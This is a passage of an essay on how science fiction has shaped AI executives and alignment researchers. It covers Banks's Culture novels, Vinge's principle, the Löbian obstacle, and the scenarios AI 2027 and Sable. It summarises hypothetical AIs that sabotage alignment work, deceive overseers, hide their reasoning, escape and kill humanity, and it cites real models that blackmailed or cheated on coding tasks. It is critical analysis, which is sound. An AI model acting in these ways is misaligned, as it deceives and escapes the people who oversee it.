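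A superintelligence could still sincerely want humans to have a nice time, as the Minds do, but we can't rely on its intelligence to make it want that. Banks sometimes seemed to see this. He briefly stated the alignment problem in 1994, when he wrote that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us and that it might be possible to design their software to make this less likely. By 2010 he was talking about developing AIs and letting them "be themselves", and hoped we might invent some that were "smarter and more decent than we are". He thought debates about what AIs would be like were premature, but probably still worth having.

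### Starting from a solved problem

A novelist doesn't have to explain how to build a safe superintelligence. Banks opened his essay by saying that the Culture is only a story. A novelist can treat a problem as solved in order to ask what comes next, and Banks asked whether people would be content if they were no longer needed, and what a happy society owes its miserable neighbours. A writer who had to solve the engineering first would never reach these questions. They are also questions about alignment, since somebody has to decide what a well-behaved machine should aim for.

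Schiller, in *The Culture War*, an essay on the series' billionaire fans, thought readers disagreed because Banks cared how a communist utopia would run but avoided showing how anyone got there. A socialist can assume that socialism built it, a libertarian can credit the free market, and an AI executive can presumably credit a company. Banks told CNN in 2008 that "The Culture isn't us", and he doubted that humans could manage anything like it without changing their genes. Those caveats are a defence of the novels, but not of anyone who offers them as a picture of what AI is likely to bring.

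Other readers have found plenty to dislike in Banks's utopia. Jacobs, in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, called it liberalism on the largest possible scale, with "dark places" that nobody can understand without first understanding the Minds. In November 2026, Raven announced in *cultural critique commencing* that he would reread all of Banks's science fiction with Jacobs's argument in mind. He had long wondered how left-wing fans and "market-fundamentalist titans of the tech world" could admire the same society, and he took from Jacobs the answer that both groups are more liberal than they like to think. Raven also thought that few writers of utopias had shown their readers so much of the unpleasant side.

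Much of the criticism comes from Banks's own characters. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes passages in which Horza tells a Culture agent that her people are "ruled by your machines" and have reached an evolutionary dead end. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the composer Ziller remarks that people who have removed every danger from their lives find those lives so hollow that they invent imitation dangers.

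The Minds also make terrible mistakes. *Look to Windward* is about the aftermath of a civil war that the Culture caused by meddling in another society, and some of the Minds in *Excession* conspire to trick a brutal species into war. Banks told Strange Horizons that the civil war was "the Culture getting it wrong", and that the Culture was horrified and would do better next time. These are errors of judgement, or crimes committed for a good cause. Banks let the Minds be arrogant, devious and wrong, but he seldom let readers doubt that the Culture as a whole means well. A misaligned Mind might behave in many of the same ways without meaning well.

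### Who in the AI industry has cited the Culture?

Several people who run AI companies have praised these novels, though commentators often make more of the praise than the words support.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has mentioned Iain M. Banks's Culture novels most often. Boucher and McAvan trace his remarks to an April 2018 post calling the series "brilliant", a 2020 episode of DeepMind's own podcast and a 2023 interview. On the podcast, he said while explaining human-level AI that the series represents how the universe would look once humanity "has built AI and co-exists with it". The show notes for the 2023 interview, The Ezra Klein Show's *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity’s Hardest Problems. It Already Has*, list *Consider Phlebas* among the books he recommended. Boucher and McAvan also quote him as calling the novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI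 future", but they cite the post and the interview together, so it isn't clear which source each phrase comes from.

DeepMind has a meeting room named after Banks, according to The Economist's *To understand the tech lords, look to their libraries*. Hassabis has also picked up Vinge's vocabulary. In a conversation published in June by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he predicted that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". This shows that he admires the books and uses the words. "Formative" suggests a stronger influence, but he didn't name a decision that the novels had changed.

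Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, wrote in June 2018 that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Carroll reproduces the post in *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*. Musk was describing his politics, not his expectations of AI. He has also named SpaceX's floating rocket-landing platforms after ships in Banks's Culture novels, and Boucher and McAvan report that the firm that manages his wealth is called Excession, which is also the title of one of the novels.

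Musk's views on AI don't follow Banks's Culture novels. Vice noted in 2015 that he was reading *Excession* a few months after warning that a superintelligence might drug us to keep us happy, and that "We'll be like a pet labrador if we're lucky". Banks had cheerfully called the people on Culture ships "pets". Musk apparently enjoyed the books while dreading something very like the world in them. The closest the novels come to influencing one of his decisions is his company's brain implant, which Schiller describes as loosely modelled on the "neural laces" in Culture citizens' heads. A novel may have suggested that product, but this isn't evidence of where he got his beliefs about superintelligence.

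Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the most substantial use of Banks. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on how AI might improve the world, retells Banks's novel *The Player of Games* near the end. The game of Azad is so complex that people's play reflects their philosophy. Amodei wrote that Gurgeh's victory over the emperor shows that the Culture's values are a winning strategy even in a game designed by a ruthless society.

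Taken alone, this would be fictional evidence, because it treats a game, an emperor and a result that Banks invented as if somebody had observed them. But Amodei went on to argue, without relying on the novel, that these values win because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". Most people agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and from there it is a short step to thinking that everyone's children deserve the same protection. He thought that enough steps like this lead to democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could help people get there sooner. Whether or not he is right, the novel illustrates his argument about human history, much as *Erewhon* illustrated Turing's argument.

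Amodei's essay is about AI, but it oddly leaves out the Minds, the superintelligent machines that choose Gurgeh to go to Azad. One of their drones blackmails him into going, and they hide the purpose of the trip from him. If the match he wins there shows anything about the Culture's values, it shows them winning when machines manage events without asking permission.

Amodei came closer to machine rule in an earlier passage about work. He suggested that AI systems might one day run the economy and give resources to humans based on what the systems thought it made sense to reward. This closely resembles "The Evitable Conflict", but he cited neither Asimov nor Banks, and he offered the idea as one of several possibilities that all had "tons of possible problems". *Machina Deus*, a post on the blog Continuations, nevertheless found in the essay "a deep longing for a submission to gods". Its evidence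 included the essay's ending, which refers to the Culture, and the essay's title, which comes from a poem. The blogger had also asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom it associated with "loving grace", and it answered Jesus Christ. A chatbot's association with the phrase is hardly evidence of what Amodei longs for.

### Do the novels make machine rule seem normal?

Boucher and McAvan, who teach literature at Deakin University in Australia, have made the most detailed case that this enthusiasm matters. They argue that the novels "normalise a post-political order" in which superintelligent systems govern on everyone's behalf. AI companies expect their technology to put many people out of work before it makes everyone rich, and the Culture gives them an attractive picture of that later prosperity to point to while people are losing their jobs.

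They pay particular attention to Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which blackmails, sabotages and occasionally kills to improve other societies. They compare it to the "state of exception", the legal theorist Carl Schmitt's term for a ruler's power to suspend ordinary rules in an emergency. They think a reader who misses the irony could conclude that a superior intellect is entitled to manipulate people for their own good.

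Their strongest argument is about plot. Banks gave some of his best speeches to critics of the Culture, such as Horza and Ziller, but he made those critics lose and defeated or discredited the alternatives, which leaves the Culture as the only decent place to live. Banks more or less agreed, telling Strange Horizons that he had tried hard to make the Culture look like the villains in *Consider Phlebas*, but that his books probably endorsed its point of view too much.

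The evidence about the industry is weaker. Boucher and McAvan's abstract lists Sam Altman among the men who have declared a preference for Banks, but in the article only commentators connect him with the Culture. They summarise Amodei as saying that the Culture wins because it uses AI to avoid competition and violence, which isn't the reason he gave. They also shorten Banks's sentence about "passengers, pets and parasites" so that it seems to describe humans throughout the Culture, when he was writing about starships. They claim that Special Circumstances aims to set back other societies' technology, whereas Banks wrote that the Culture's preferred methods were meant to help those societies develop their own potential.

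These mistakes don't refute the argument, since a critic needn't accept Banks's account of his own invention. A larger problem is that nobody has compared executives who read Banks with executives who didn't. A company that wanted to build superintelligence and get rich would have reason to describe the result as a paradise even if *Consider Phlebas* had never been published. Boucher and McAvan allow for this, saying that science fiction's influence isn't "strictly determinative" and describing the novels as ready-made material for justifying a vision. On their account, the novels supply words and images, and perhaps some reassurance.

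Banks supplied better evidence for their worry than the remark about pets. The Culture's citizens vote on whatever they like, but a Hub or some other machine usually carries out the result. On a starship, he wrote, even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" when the passengers suggest a detour to look at a supernova, but the ship decides whether to go. Banks could treat this as a joke about manners because he had made the ship fond of its passengers.

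## Has science fiction influenced the people who study AI?

Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about what they read for pleasure. Their pilot study, *What AI researchers read*, found that literature played a role in six areas: the focus of research, choice of career, forming a community, explaining the science, thinking about ethics, and imagining future societies.

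The examples of influence on technical work are modest. In *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (2022), Dillon describes a researcher in network technology whose team read William Gibson's *Neuromancer* when it came out. The researcher said the novel didn't give them their ideas but made them think about a cooler interface. Another researcher, who studies computers and emotion, said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Dillon thinks direct influence is very rare and that many famous cases are apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed communications satellites in a letter to *Wireless World*, not in a story. But Marvin Minsky did spend six months trying and failing to design a pulley for the space elevator in one of Clarke's novels.

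Stories seem to have mattered more to people's careers and sense of belonging. One interviewee had wanted to become the real Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in Asimov's stories. A major research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this to mean she should read them. Dillon worries that such signals could also keep people out.

On ethics, one interviewee said Andrei Tarkovsky's films had helped them think about what minds are in a way the philosophical literature had not. Another said *Madame Bovary* had helped cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. For imagined futures, interviewees mentioned Kim Stanley Robinson's *Mars* trilogy, the Culture novels, and the Bloomsbury group as a model for life without work. None of these examples is about a machine that pursues the wrong goal. Researchers mentioned *The Terminator* partly as something they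 had to deal with when they talked to the public, and some started from it to explain why their work was nothing like it.

A study like this can't show that reading changed anyone's technical work. It has no comparison group of similar researchers who don't read novels, and a child who already loves robots is likely to pick up Asimov and remember him fondly. Testing for an effect would require comparing what readers and non-readers built, rather than asking readers what had influenced them. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard present their six areas as a basis for that kind of research. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) instead studied one person, using the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's papers to describe how literature influenced his life and work.

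### Page 47

Yudkowsky has written more than once about how one book affected him. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a mailing-list post he wrote as a teenager, he recalled reading on page 47 of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* that history would reach a singularity and the world would "pass beyond our understanding". He thought "Yes, he's right", and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

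He told the story again in *The ways of child prodigies* (2005), writing that picking the book at random off a shelf had "catapulted" him into his current life. By then he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had helped found in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Page 47 is from Vinge's commentary on "Bookworm, Run!", not from a story. The sentence that struck Yudkowsky comes almost immediately after Campbell's rejection letter, in the passage that Arbital quotes at the start of its entry on Vingean uncertainty. Vinge had failed to write about an amplified human, and he concluded that his failure revealed something about the future. Yudkowsky read that conclusion and built a career on it. This is an unusually clear case of the difficulty of depicting greater intelligence, rather than anything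 in a plot, changing what somebody did.

The page gave him a subject but no view about alignment. At first he was sure that "the Powers will be ethical" (Vinge's word for the godlike minds of *A Fire Upon the Deep*), and that he would therefore survive and become one. Nothing on page 47 supports this, since a world beyond our understanding could contain any sort of Power. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for spare atoms anyway if efficiency required it. Even so, he called the singularity "the only sane way to go". He later became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. He had read the page before he held either position, so it can't explain why he changed his mind.

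Other people in Yudkowsky's circle also credit Vinge. After Vinge died in March 2024, a tribute on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, called him a major influence on the site's entire culture. In the same thread, *vernor vinge who coined the term technological singularity*, another reader called *A Fire Upon the Deep* "literally life-changing". The tribute's writer also remembered a talk from about 2009 in which Vinge suggested how to tell good superior beings from bad ones. The bad ones nearly always try to pull you deeper into their influence, whereas the good ones leave you better able to manage without them. One commenter had since come to doubt this principle, because children also entangle themselves in your life and nobody thinks them evil. The tribute shows someone taking a belief about how a misaligned mind would behave from a novelist, but the belief came from a classroom talk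 rather than his fiction. Memorial threads also attract admirers, so this one may overstate Vinge's influence.

### Trusting a smarter successor

MIRI's research extended the novelist's problem of imagining a smarter mind to machines. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* supposes that people probably won't design a superintelligence directly, but will build a less capable system that then improves itself or builds something better. Whether the result is safe depends on how well the first system judges its successor.

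A system can't judge a smarter successor by working out what the successor would do in every situation and checking that nothing looks wrong, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. According to the agenda, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the "Vingean principle" after Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* distinguishes it from Vinge's Law, which is only about fictional characters. A commenter there objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. That is true in theory, given an absurd amount of time, but a system that did the same for its successor would in effect already be running the successor.

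The first system therefore has to approve its successor's design without knowing what the successor will do. People already reason this way. Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to believe it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible games. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. The usual mathematical model of a rational agent, which chooses whatever action has the best expected result, is little help here because it assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which would include the successor's moves.

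Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that rely on formal proofs. They thought it unlikely that real AI systems would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered this the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

Suppose that machine A acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. It could build a cleverer machine, B, which would follow the same rule and use the same mathematics. A can't list B's actions, but it can prove that B will take only actions that B has proved safe. To approve B, A must also infer that an action is safe from the fact that B has proved it safe. This inference looks harmless because A and B use the same mathematics.

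A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. Write □P for "this mathematical system can prove P". For any consistent system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, Löb showed that

if the system proves (□P → P), then it proves P.

Suppose A can prove that any proof of "flooding the valley is safe" would be correct. Then A can already prove that flooding the valley is safe, even if the valley is full of people. A needs this assurance about every action B might take, so it would be able to prove that every action is safe, and its safety rule would forbid nothing. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

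A could avoid the obstacle by checking B's proof for each action, but it would have to know the actions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. It could also give B weaker mathematics, because a system can prove that weaker systems are sound, as Yudkowsky explains in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. B would then have to give its own successor still weaker mathematics, even though each successor is meant to be an improvement. A also can't simply trust B without a reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that agents which trust their future selves in this way may put a task off forever, because they can always do it later.

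Researchers have found partial solutions, but according to *Embedded Agency*, these apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as one that aims for a good enough result instead of the best. Research on the problem continues, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites this work as background to its own results.

Science fiction supplied the name of the problem and, through Yudkowsky, probably some of the interest in it. The obstacle itself comes from mathematical logic, and someone who had never heard of Vinge could have run into it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* also cites the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and named after a logician. It is a program that would rewrite its own code after proving that it should. A novelist and a self-improving machine also need to know different things about a smarter mind. Vinge needed to know what his amplified human would do before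 he could write the sequel, which stayed unwritten. Machine A needs only a good reason to believe that B's actions will be safe, and mathematicians could work on that.

### The man who lost his hardware

Yudkowsky found that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people asked if he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* explains why he objected to the comparison even when nobody claimed the stories were true.

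Yudkowsky thought that correcting for Bostrom's good-story bias wasn't enough, because a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give several outcomes and a probability for each. To show how this would look in a novel, Yudkowsky wrote a scene in which a man boards an alien spacecraft armed with a titanium sword (30 per cent probability), a crowbar (20 per cent) or a black disc from Stonehenge (45 per cent). An author has to choose one weapon, and every other detail too, down to the colour of a character's earrings. A title like *The Matrix* puts all those choices under one name, which makes them feel like a single idea.

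He then asked why anyone should consider that idea in particular. He described the future in *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so a 100-bit proposition is one possibility among 2^100, or about a million million million million million. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would narrow these down to four, and two more would identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to find a possibility that deserves attention. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has skipped that step and taken the possibility from a film. The 100 bits are only an illustration, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

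Films also influence which questions people ask about AI. *The Matrix* makes people think about a war between two sides and ask who will win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how people build the first AI. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy, as if those were the only choices.

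Yudkowsky noticed people objecting that a very smart AI had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the same tone they might have used if the war had taken place on another planet. This is what he meant by fictional evidence, and viewers use it even though they don't literally believe the films. His best example is a time he caught himself doing it. He didn't measure how often people do this or how much it changes their conclusions.

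During a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone remarked that Vinge didn't seem to think that connecting brains to computers would increase intelligence much. They cited Tunç Blumenthal in *Marooned in Realtime*, who is the most advanced of the time travellers but doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly, "But Tunç lost most of his hardware! He was crippled!" Then he realised that Tunç wasn't crippled, because he had never existed. As he wrote, "There is no *was* of Tunç Blumenthal." He could properly say that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might have nothing to do with Vinge's forecasts.

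Vinge had an obvious reason to take away Tunç's equipment. Tunç left civilisation later than the other travellers, so by the novel's logic he should be the closest to superhuman. With all his equipment, he would have been the amplified human whom Campbell said nobody could write about, and far too clever for a murder mystery. Taking it away made him a manageable character. Vinge may have had other motives, but if this was one of them, a way to avoid depicting a superior mind had become a data point about brain-computer interfaces. The data point was also misleading, because writers who can't portray a superior mind tend to weaken it.

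The example misled people even about Vinge's own views. His 1993 paper had listed a very close link between user and computer among the routes to superhuman intelligence. Anyone could have looked this up, but the character came to mind first. Yudkowsky was right about the plot, but in his reply he made the same mistake as the person he was answering, though he had spent years on the subject and was about as well placed as anyone to notice. Still, this is one anecdote from one conversation, and Yudkowsky doesn't say that Tunç changed anyone's mind.

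An unstated premise is harder to challenge than an explicit reference to a fictional character. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In 76 per cent of the 1,943 conclusions extracted, the supporting argument relied on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Guests who disagreed about extinction differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed about whether people could recover from a failure. A lifetime of stories in which people always recover might encourage the belief that they could, but so might a career spent fixing ordinary software. The paper didn't examine where the guests' beliefs came from.

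### Can a story be a thought experiment?

Novelists can reply to Yudkowsky that fiction is a form of thought experiment. In a tribute that File 770 printed after Vinge's death, his friend and fellow novelist David Brin called their art "gedankenexperimentation", from the German for "thought experiment". Dillon similarly defends stories as virtual worlds in which readers can explore a possible future in detail. Alignment researchers can hardly object to invention in itself, since they also use invented examples, such as Bostrom's sand-counting machine.

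A good thought experiment lets the reader check each step without trusting its inventor. The sand-counter will count less sand if someone switches it off, and this stays true if we move it to another beach or decide that it loses in the end. Asimov's "Runaround" passes the same test, because a reader who doesn't believe in Speedy can still see how two balanced rules might trap a robot. Tunç's story in *Marooned in Realtime* fails the test, because it shows a man who has lost most of his intelligence but gives no argument for how much a brain-computer interface would add to anyone's.

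The stronger defence is that a novel is an informal simulation, in which the author sets up a situation and sees what follows. Weather forecasters run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in thirty runs out of fifty, they have some grounds for putting the chance of rain at 60 per cent. A novel is a single run, and its author can change events to suit the plot. Reading more novels helps a little, since someone who has read about a hundred different futures may be less attached to any one of them. But it can't correct an error that all the novels share, such as the assumption, in every saga set after a war with machines, that some people survive.

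The simulation also fails where alignment researchers most need it. Novelists can often imagine how a frightened official would behave, because they have been frightened and have met officials, but they can't simulate how a superintelligence would think. In *Terminator 2*, the operators' panic is believable and worth thinking about in advance, but Skynet's response is only what the scriptwriters could come up with.

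## Do scenarios written by AI researchers avoid the same problems?

Forecasters could fix some of the weaknesses of novels by playing the future through many times instead of once, publishing a probability for each step, and refusing to change events to suit the plot. Gwern Branwen's "It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World" (2022), about an AI that breaks loose during training, was an early attempt at a more careful story. Branwen, an independent writer on AI, linked many of the story's steps to real machine-learning papers. The two best-known scenarios followed in 2025.

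### An "impossible task"

*AI 2027* (2025) is a website by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a "detailed fictional scenario" and reported that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly.

The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over more and more of its research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and has begun to work against the company. Researchers notice signs of this, and a committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on and the AIs kill everyone in 2030, while in the other it slows down and humans keep control.

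AI 2027 gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" but calls this "an impossible task", like predicting how a third world war would go. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and took comments from more than a hundred readers. This is an improvement on a novelist working through a story once. But the players were all human, so they could no more think like a superintelligence than a novelist could.

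AI 2027 admits this just before its story splits. It warns that it is now guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting "the chess moves of a player who is much better than us". Vinge's Law therefore applies to forecasters too. The scenario could have ended there with the claim that the machine would find a way to win, but it continues because, it explains, much of the project's value lies in being concrete.

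Like much fiction, *AI 2027* tells readers what a superintelligence achieves without showing how. In the race ending, Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop the project, and it makes sure that none appears. The closest thing to a sample of its influence on politicians is the line "I've heard from Senator X that she's interested in such-and-such", which leaves the clever part blank. By mid-2028 the copies of Agent-5 have lived through a century in six months, because they think about 200 times faster than people. That is long enough for institutions to rise and fall among them, but the scenario doesn't describe any.

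The scenario also gives its AIs easy problems. They have little difficulty persuading the committee because its members had already decided that things were probably fine. Yudkowsky recommended that novelists give a superintelligence easy problems too, but the choice is easier to justify here because a real superintelligence might well prefer to target people who want to be convinced. The AIs eventually kill people with biological weapons and drones, which human authors could think of.

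The scenario does avoid several conventions of the films. Agent-4 doesn't hate anybody or suddenly wake up, and it doesn't try to escape. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, Lifland explained why it stays. An AI that escaped would have few computers to run on and might get caught, but one that stayed could design its own successor and then advise the company and the government. There is also no war between humans and machines. After becoming superintelligent, the AIs wait more than two years, until they can run factories without human help, and meanwhile most people believe that alignment has been solved.

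One event in *AI 2027* does look like a plot device. Agent-4 gets caught even though it is very good at appearing trustworthy, and without that discovery there would be no vote and no second ending. *AI 2027* gives a technical explanation: adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its alignment work, as though it had been spending effort on sabotage. That could happen, but readers who take the scenario as a guide may expect a warning and a meeting to discuss it.

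Lifland said that he and his coauthors wrote two endings partly to show what success might look like and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain. They also tried to write a better slowdown, one that would work even if alignment took much longer than two or three months, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. As with Vinge's sequel about an amplified human, they learned something from a story they couldn't write, though their obstacle was the behaviour of governments rather than the cleverness of a machine.

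### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI devote the middle third of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary, the story is set in the near future, when a company named Galvanic finishes training Sable and gives it a large batch of mathematics problems. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, so people can't easily read its thoughts. It escapes, gathers money and helpers, and looks for ways to gain power. Eventually it releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but later causes cancers, and people come to depend on AI for treatments.

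For most of the story, Sable is clever but still comprehensible. It puts off making itself much smarter because it can't yet be sure that a smarter version would want the same things. This worry is sensible, and MIRI studied the same problem. The delay is also very convenient for the authors, because it keeps Sable at a level where they can describe its plans, and its tools are hacking, bribery and biology, which readers already know about. Once Sable does become far more intelligent, the story moves quickly to the outcome, in which everyone dies.

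Yudkowsky and Soares claim less for their story than the *AI 2027* team did. In *Resources for Part II*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have explored several. They included it because stories can be compelling "in ways that dry reason cannot". That is a good reason to write one, but Tversky and Kahneman worried about scenarios because they can be compelling.

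### The cost of detail

Each detail in a scenario is another chance to be wrong. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely, and that the steps are independent, meaning that whether one happens makes no difference to the others. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 per cent. A reader who stops after each step to ask whether it is plausible will say yes ten times, and the story will still probably go wrong somewhere.

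Real events are often connected, so a scenario in which each step follows from the last can be much more credible than one with the same number of separate surprises. An AI that has fooled its company's monitors, for example, is more likely to fool a government's. If each of ten steps is 95 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

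Forecasters who choose the most likely event every time can still produce an unlikely scenario. Lifland gave the example on AXRP of something extraordinary that has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. The best guess for any particular month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67 per cent, so a scenario without one is less likely than not. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably contained too few strange events. But any particular strange event is very unlikely, and critics will point that out if a scenario includes it.

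The authors had little confidence in some of their guesses. They had to decide on Agent-4's goals, and chose a mixture of drives, such as gaining knowledge and influence, that had begun as means to other goals and become ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving this a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. A forecaster's list would show that probability alongside the alternatives, but the story gives Agent-4 these drives without mentioning either.

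### When the route doesn't matter

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this in "Why did you pick this setup?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that any guess about the exact path will probably be wrong, but say that Sable's story "arbitrarily follows one route among many that all lead to the same endpoint".

The reply can work. Suppose each of Sable's ten steps still has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, but Sable can usually find a substitute for a failed step, which raises its chance of getting past each stage to 98 per cent. The story as written still has an 11 per cent chance of coming true, but the chance of a takeover is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. This is Vingean uncertainty again, because the winner is easier to predict than the moves.

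The argument that many routes lead to extinction doesn't help with the steps that every route shares. All versions of Sable's story need an AI with goals incompatible with human survival that people fail to stop. If there is only a 30 per cent chance of such an AI, the chance of this kind of extinction can't be higher than 30 per cent, even if the AI could release a thousand different viruses. It is therefore a waste of time for critics to attack the virus or for defenders to think up a better one. The debate has to be about the shared steps, and the story can't settle it because it assumes them.

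We also can't tell which steps are replaceable by checking whether the story survives without them. AI in Context retold the book in a 40-minute video and explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it simplified or cut several plot points and made Sable more like current systems. The story still held together, but it would have done so even if those steps were essential, because a storyteller decides how it ends.

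Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told AXRP that once misaligned AIs are running everything, the loss of human control is overdetermined. But he put the chance that such AIs would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, and said that many of his co-authors had been close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. Sparing people would take very little of the AIs' resources, so even a slight concern for humans might be enough. The reply that many routes lead to the same outcome therefore supports the scenario's loss of human control, but not the extinction at the end.

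The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book also describes a less dramatic route. Things go mostly fine until, on an ordinary day, AIs acting together become able to cut humanity out if they tried. This would make a dull film, and Bostrom's good-story bias suggests that we should take the scenario more seriously for that reason.

### Are these scenarios just science fiction?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticized Yudkowsky and Soares for writing parables instead of giving evidence. The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, and said that people had told them their own work would destroy the world. In the book's main chapter on misalignment, they counted about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI called Mink, but found almost no research on real systems. They wrote that the ideas "might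 make for interesting speculative fiction", but argued that a theory which makes no predictions about present AI and "only ever explains data after the fact" is closer to theology than to science.

The book's supplement lists real cases, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answered that these are human vices and so are weak evidence that AIs have alien motives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the motives needn't be alien to be dangerous, because one selfish human with superhuman intelligence might be disastrous. Another commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving one's trainers, may not appear until a system is capable of it, and that when researchers produce it in a test, people dismiss the test as artificial.

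The complaint about evidence is strongest where a parable replaces an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares answered the suggestion that slow progress would make AI safer with a story about captive dragons, which roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. But Yudkowsky and Soares simply assume this outcome, when the dispute is about whether gradual growth would give the owners time to learn how to tame the dragons. Barnett and colleagues made this objection, but then supported their own side with the example of genetically enhanced humans, who would supposedly pass through intermediate stages at which people could correct mistakes. These superhumans are hypothetical too, so both sides need to show why AI would resemble their example.

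Reviewers had doubts about Sable as a story, too. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it a "sci-fi parable". Scott Alexander, who had rewritten *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, thought Sable's story sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. A reader who finds the story silly may also reject the argument, even though it doesn't depend on the story.

Some scholars make the same criticism of all forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls such AI the largest "sociotechnical fiction" of our time, meaning something imaginary that scientists and companies present with the authority of science, so that people don't recognise it as fiction. Such fictions are easier to produce than facts, and they attract investment by making a technology seem inevitable. Fears attract investment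 as well as hopes, because a machine powerful enough to end the world also seems valuable to own.

This is a fair warning about *AI 2027*, whose charts and decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement. But its authors labelled it a scenario and said which parts they were unsure of, so it is a poor example of fiction that nobody recognises as fiction. They also want AI companies to slow down, which makes it less likely that they wrote it to help those companies raise money. Even if the companies did profit from the forecast, that wouldn't show whether it is true. The paper's description of general AI as lacking "technical feasibility" is also harder to defend now that AI systems do so much AI research.

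*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) raises a different concern, that visions of AI's future treat it as already decided and so narrow the choices governments consider. The paper compares a text by MIRI with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to speed up, and a text by a research institute concerned with present harms such as surveillance. Because it uses only one text from each camp, its conclusion is more an interpretation than a finding. *AI 2027* partly addresses the concern by making the outcome depend on a committee's 6–4 vote. But both endings start from the same race between the United States and China, and a reader might not think to ask how the two countries could have avoided it. Its authors said that neither ending was a recommendation, and in 2026 they published a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what they thought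 governments should do.

### Changing the forecast without changing the story

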